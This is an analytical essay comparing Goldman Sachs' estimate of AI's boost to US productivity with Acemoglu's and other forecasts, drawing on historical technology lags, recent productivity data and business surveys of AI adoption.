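Even 6.1% is more than Goldman Sachs added to its forecasts. The bank said the net effect would be smaller because its forecasts already included gains from information technology, some of which AI would replace, and because underlying productivity growth was slowing. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), the bank raised its US growth forecast by 0.1pp for 2027 and by 0.4pp for 2034. If the boost rises steadily between those years, it adds up to about 2% of GDP.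 Briggs reaches 6.1% by leaving out those two effects, so roughly two-thirds of AI's contribution replaces growth Goldman already expected from other sources or makes up for the slowdown.

### Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1%

Daron Acemoglu used a similar method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got a far smaller result. He explained the steps in an interview with Nathan and Grimberg:

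- AI could affect 19.9% of US tasks, a share he based on the work of Eloundou and colleagues.
- Automation would be worth the cost within ten years for 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by an average of 27%, which makes 1.2% of labour costs overall.
- Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs in his calculation, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade.

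His estimate was 0.71% in the April 2024 paper and 0.66% in the June interview. Both fall to 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, such as those that depend on context. Investment in AI would bring the rise in GDP to about 0.9%.

Briggs compares Acemoglu's 0.53% with his own 9.2%, which is 17 times as large. However, Acemoglu's figure is for ten years, while the 9.2% is for full adoption. For GDP over the next decade, Goldman's estimate is 6.1% and Acemoglu's is 0.9%, so Goldman's is about seven times as large.

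Briggs attributes 4.6 points of the 8.7-point difference in total factor productivity to the share of tasks that AI automates, almost all of it because Acemoglu counts only tasks that are worth automating. Another 2.4 points come from moving workers to other jobs and creating new tasks. Together these account for just over 80% of the gap, and the rest comes from larger cost savings and higher output from workers who keep their jobs. Acemoglu left out a study in which programmers saved 56%, because the task was unusually simple. Including it would have raised his estimated saving from 27% to 36%.

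Briggs's argument about moving workers is weaker than it looks, because Acemoglu's formula already accounts for ordinary re-employment. The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, which states that the national gain equals the share of costs affected multiplied by the saving. The theorem assumes that the economy puts the saved labour to equally valuable use elsewhere, so re-employment adds to Acemoglu's figure only if workers move into new work that is worth more than the old. Briggs expects AI to create such work, while Acemoglu does not count on it.

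### Whether automation will pay

Half of the gap thus depends on Acemoglu's 23%, his weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which software interprets images. A firm may have to pay for a custom vision system to inspect its own products, whereas millions of users can share the same language model.

Briggs conceded in 2024 that many exposed tasks were not worth automating and might not become so within ten years. He expected costs to fall, as they usually do with new technology, and estimated eventual savings of several thousand dollars per worker per year. His colleague Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, disagreed in the same collection. Covello doubted that AI would ever become cheap enough to automate a large share of tasks, and pointed out that the internet had been a low-cost alternative from the start.

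Briggs has been right about the price of AI itself. Goldman Sachs' *China's advances could boost AI impact on global GDP* describes how DeepSeek and other Chinese companies reportedly built sophisticated models at a lower cost, which Briggs thought could speed up adoption. The price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen many times over. AI can also do far more than in 2024, so 4.6% now looks too low as a limit on the share of tasks for which using AI would be profitable.

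Reorganising a business around AI is expensive even when the models get cheaper. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton who has studied several firms adopting AI, found real productivity gains that took hard work and a lot of money to achieve. Acemoglu was right to consider the cost of automation, though his percentage may be wrong.

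### Other forecasts

Most forecasts since 2023 are lower than Goldman's. In Cunningham's comparison, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise US productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. In 2025 the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4-1.3pp a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries such as the US and Britain. Goldman's figure is just above the top of that range. An IMF team expects a total gain of about 1% over five years in Europe.

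Several of the low forecasts share inputs, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Penn Wharton and the IMF team both use the 23% figure from the computer vision study. The high forecasts overlap too. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5pp a year partly because Goldman had estimated it, so their work cannot be used to confirm Goldman's estimate.

Using different inputs in the same formula can change the estimate tenfold. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu. Based on their own reading of the evidence, they got a median of 0.68pp a year, compared with his 0.07pp.

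In May 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek came close to Goldman's result with a much simpler calculation. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and they account for 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. They added 1 percentage point to annual growth because those workers would also speed up innovation. Goldman's baseline leaves out this effect, so it could be too low if AI greatly accelerates research.

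### Productivity data in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 Goldman's economist Ronnie Walker still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the US economy. Companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks reported a median productivity gain of around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. Lichtenberg adds that only 10% of S&P 500 management teams had quantified AI's effect on any such task, and those with good results had more reason to publish them.

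A 30% rise in output per worker means the same work takes 23% less labour, which is close to Acemoglu's 27%. His assumption about the size of the savings looks fairly accurate so far, and the larger uncertainty is how much work AI will affect. If one worker in twenty became 30% more productive, national productivity would rise by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is 0.5 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss among the usual fluctuations.

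Productivity growth has not doubled in the national figures. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.5% before the pandemic, but Goldman Sachs had already put the average for the previous five years at 2% in *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* (2025). Generative AI was hardly in use for part of that time. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

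Productivity has grown much faster in some industries. In information, professional services and finance, output per worker has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with a trend of 2.2%, according to an analysis by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research in Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). These industries produce about a quarter of US private output, so the extra 2.8pp adds roughly 0.7pp a year to productivity growth across the private economy. If AI were responsible for all of it, the US would already be getting nearly half of the 1.5pp boost Goldman estimated.

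AI is unlikely to be responsible for all of the improvement in productivity. In the information sector, output rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while employment fell by 10%, but some of those job cuts may have reversed over-hiring during the pandemic. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times noted that the improvement began in 2022, as interest rates rose and well before today's AI agents. He also found little sign of it in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy much the same AI.

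## When the gains arrive, and the comparison with electric motors and computers

Hatzius and colleagues assume that the gains arrive over ten years, beginning "around the time when roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI". They do not predict when that will be, so weak national productivity figures in 2026 do not contradict their 2023 estimate.

A later Goldman Sachs article describes the same gain as "assuming widespread adoption over a 10-year period". Under that wording, the ten years are the period in which AI spreads, so they could already have begun. The ten years in the 2023 wording begin only once half of businesses use AI, which could be several years later.

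Hatzius and colleagues also spread the gain over longer periods. Compared with the ten-year case, the annual boost falls to about half (0.7pp) over 20 years and to a third (0.5pp) over 30. Output per worker ends up about 15% higher in every case, but after the first ten years it is 7% higher in the 20-year case and 5% higher in the 30-year case.

The 15% total is also an assumption, because the five studies of early adopters measured how much faster productivity grew each year but not the total gain. If annual growth were 1.5 percentage points higher for 20 years, output per worker would end up about 35% higher. That is roughly what the economy would gain if AI took over all the exposed work and the workers moved to equally valuable jobs.

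### Two earlier productivity booms

The 50% mark comes from two earlier general-purpose technologies, the electric motor and the personal computer, which changed production across most industries. Hatzius and colleagues date the motor to about 1890 and the computer to 1981. In both cases they find that a productivity boom started about 20 years later, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Each boom raised annual productivity growth by around 1.5pp for ten years.

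Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the best-known explanation for such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*.

A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Drive belts carried its power to every machine at the same speed, so owners built the factory on several floors around the engine, as the history site HNN describes. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, and they gained almost nothing. The gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that factories could then be light, single-storey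 buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But that meant building a new factory, and David pointed out that owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked.

Offices also had to change before computers raised productivity. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a July 2026 note in which the Goldman economist Elsie Peng studied this delay. She estimated that each dollar of computing and telecoms hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and reorganisation. Spending on reorganisation did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The biggest gains went to the industries that spent most on redesigning work, rather than to the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

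Peng's finding supports the idea of a lag but weakens the 50% rule. If the gains depend on reorganisation, the number of businesses that have the technology is a poor predictor of when the gains will arrive.

### Problems with the comparison

The length of the lag depends on which years are chosen for the invention and the start of the boom. The last column of the table shows when an AI boom would start if each lag were counted from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

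| Starting point | Start of boom | Lag | Same lag after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor, about 1890 (Hatzius and colleagues) | About 1910 | 20 years | 2042 |
| First power stations, 1881 (David) | Early 1920s | 40 years | 2062 |
| Personal computer, 1981 (Hatzius and colleagues) | About 2001 | 20 years | 2042 |
| Personal computer, 1981 (Peng) | About 1996 | 15 years | 2037 |
| Microprocessor, 1970, with Peng's date for the boom | About 1996 | 26 years | 2048 |

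Economists usually date the computer boom from the mid-1990s, as Peng does, and by 2001 it was more than half over. The dates for electricity are also hard to reconcile with the 50% rule, since electric motors didn't supply half of factory power until around 1920, 30 years after 1890. AI's starting point is just as debatable. Deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT, took off around 2012, and a 20-year lag from then would end in 2032.

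Hatzius and colleagues use only two cases and leave out steam, which fits the pattern badly. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The IMF (2025) attributes the delay to the small share of the economy that used steam at first. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity but not for computing. Lags may be getting shorter, although three cases are too few to establish a trend. Crafts still thought it "quite plausible" that AI would have a lag, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*.

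Choosing technologies that preceded booms also makes booms look more likely than they are. Half of American adults had a smartphone by about 2013, but productivity grew slowly for the rest of the decade.

The booms of the 1920s and 1990s each had several causes. Besides electric motors, factories in the 1920s were adopting assembly lines and continuous chemical processes. In the 1990s, regulators and new competitors brought down the price of chips and telecoms equipment, and the internet became useful once enough people had joined it. Peng estimates that computing's own effect peaked at about 0.6pp, less than half the 1.5pp in the 2023 report. But her method compares industries, so it probably misses gains they all shared.

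Hatzius and colleagues point out that AI's estimated boost of 1.5 percentage points a year is about the same size as the boost from electric motors and computers. This match depends on the ten-year window, so it gives their estimate less independent support than it appears to. The same 15% gain would add only half as much per year as the earlier booms if it were spread over 20 years, and twice as much if it were spread over five. The ratings of job tasks don't show how quickly firms will adopt AI. The economists also measured the earlier booms over ten years, so they may have taken the window from the same history that their result appears to match.

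### Whether AI will spread faster

Hatzius and colleagues argued in the 2023 report that generative AI could be adopted faster than earlier technologies because people can use chatbots in plain language. They compared this to the shift from MS-DOS to Windows. MS-DOS required users of early personal computers to type commands, and Windows replaced these with pictures and menus, which let far more people use programs such as Office. ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days.

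They were right about individuals. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. But a simple interface does not change how a firm organises its work. Microsoft released the first version of Windows in 1985, about ten years before the productivity boom. A lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot may save an hour a day, but the firm produces more only if it finds another use for that hour.

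Some obstacles that held back computers are smaller for AI. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. The internet was of little use until many people were connected, but a chatbot is useful to its first user. AI can also write much of the software that a reorganisation requires.

Firms seem to be reorganising slowly. Peng found that investment in AI hardware was growing faster than computer investment had at the same stage, while spending on reorganising work was growing more slowly than in the 1990s. A survey by the Atlanta Fed implies about $280 billion of spending on software, data, reorganisation and other intangibles for AI in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level. Firms are therefore spending about 40 cents on these intangibles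 for each extra dollar of hardware, compared with at least $1.70 for computers. This comparison is rough, because official statistics miss some of the spending and much of the hardware belongs to AI and cloud companies, whose customers have not yet reorganised.

### The forecasts for 2027 and 2034

In late 2023, Goldman first estimated when the gains would arrive. It forecast a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and left its forecasts for other economies unchanged until at least 2028. By 2034, it expected AI to add a net 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in the US, 0.3 on average in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

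In an interview with Goldman Sachs a year after the 2023 report, Briggs said the forecast had not changed. About 5% of companies were using generative AI in regular production, but he had already assumed no boost before 2027.

The historical comparison does not support a start in 2027, only five years after ChatGPT's release. By late 2023 the bank was describing the earlier lags as "more than a decade" instead of about 20 years, but even that is too long for a 2027 start. The bank seems to have relied more on its expectation that US adoption would accelerate in the second half of the 2020s.

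Peng's note suggests a later start. In her data, computing slightly reduced productivity for four years and had little effect for another four. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12. Lichtenberg applies this pattern to ChatGPT and gets gains starting in about 2030 and peaking around 2034. In the national figures, the boom came 15 years after 1981, and the same delay would put AI's boom in 2037. Goldman still officially expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade.

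AI already adds about 0.1 percentage points to measured US growth, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026). This comes from investment in AI rather than from workers producing more with it, so it is not early evidence that the forecast was right.

### A quarter of businesses

Goldman tracks adoption with a Census Bureau survey that asks US businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By mid-2025 the share was about 9%.

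Much of the increase since then comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording left out simple tasks like drafting emails. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. With the new question, the share rose to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

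The Bureau changed the wording again that month. Because of an executive order, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence" and reminds them that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. The share of businesses that do not know whether they use it has risen from 10-11% in late 2025 to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

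Goldman's ten-year period starts when adoption reaches 50%, and adoption is now 25%. It has risen by about eight points a year since November 2025. At that pace, it would reach 50% around the end of 2029. If it grew by the same percentage each year, it would reach 50% in the second half of 2028. The full 15% gain would arrive ten years later, in 2038 or 2039. Adoption is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7%, and these firms employ more than half of all workers.

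The measure based on the original question is much further from the mark. It is now only about 14%, if it has grown at the same rate as the broader measure since autumn 2025.

### How deeply businesses use AI

Adoption is much higher in other surveys. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census data with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payments by customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by each firm's number of employees.

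| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who use generative AI daily at work | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| US businesses that use AI in any function | October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI at work at all | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
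| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Organisations that use AI regularly, worldwide | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The executives' answers imply that AI adoption passed 50% by late 2025, yet US productivity growth has not doubled. Allen attributes much of the gap between the surveys to firm size, because large firms use AI more and employ more people. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, which leaves most of the gap with the executives' 78% unexplained. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

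Even the Census figure is a looser measure than the one David used for electricity. His 50% was a share of factories' mechanical power, whereas the Census counts a business as an AI user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks. According to 赵, Goldman's economists put adoption at 23% in their October 2026 note and warned that this overstates automation, because most businesses have not built AI into every process where it could help.

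Among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three business functions or fewer. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a total gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5pp a year, which is about the same as the annual gain in Goldman's 30-year scenario.
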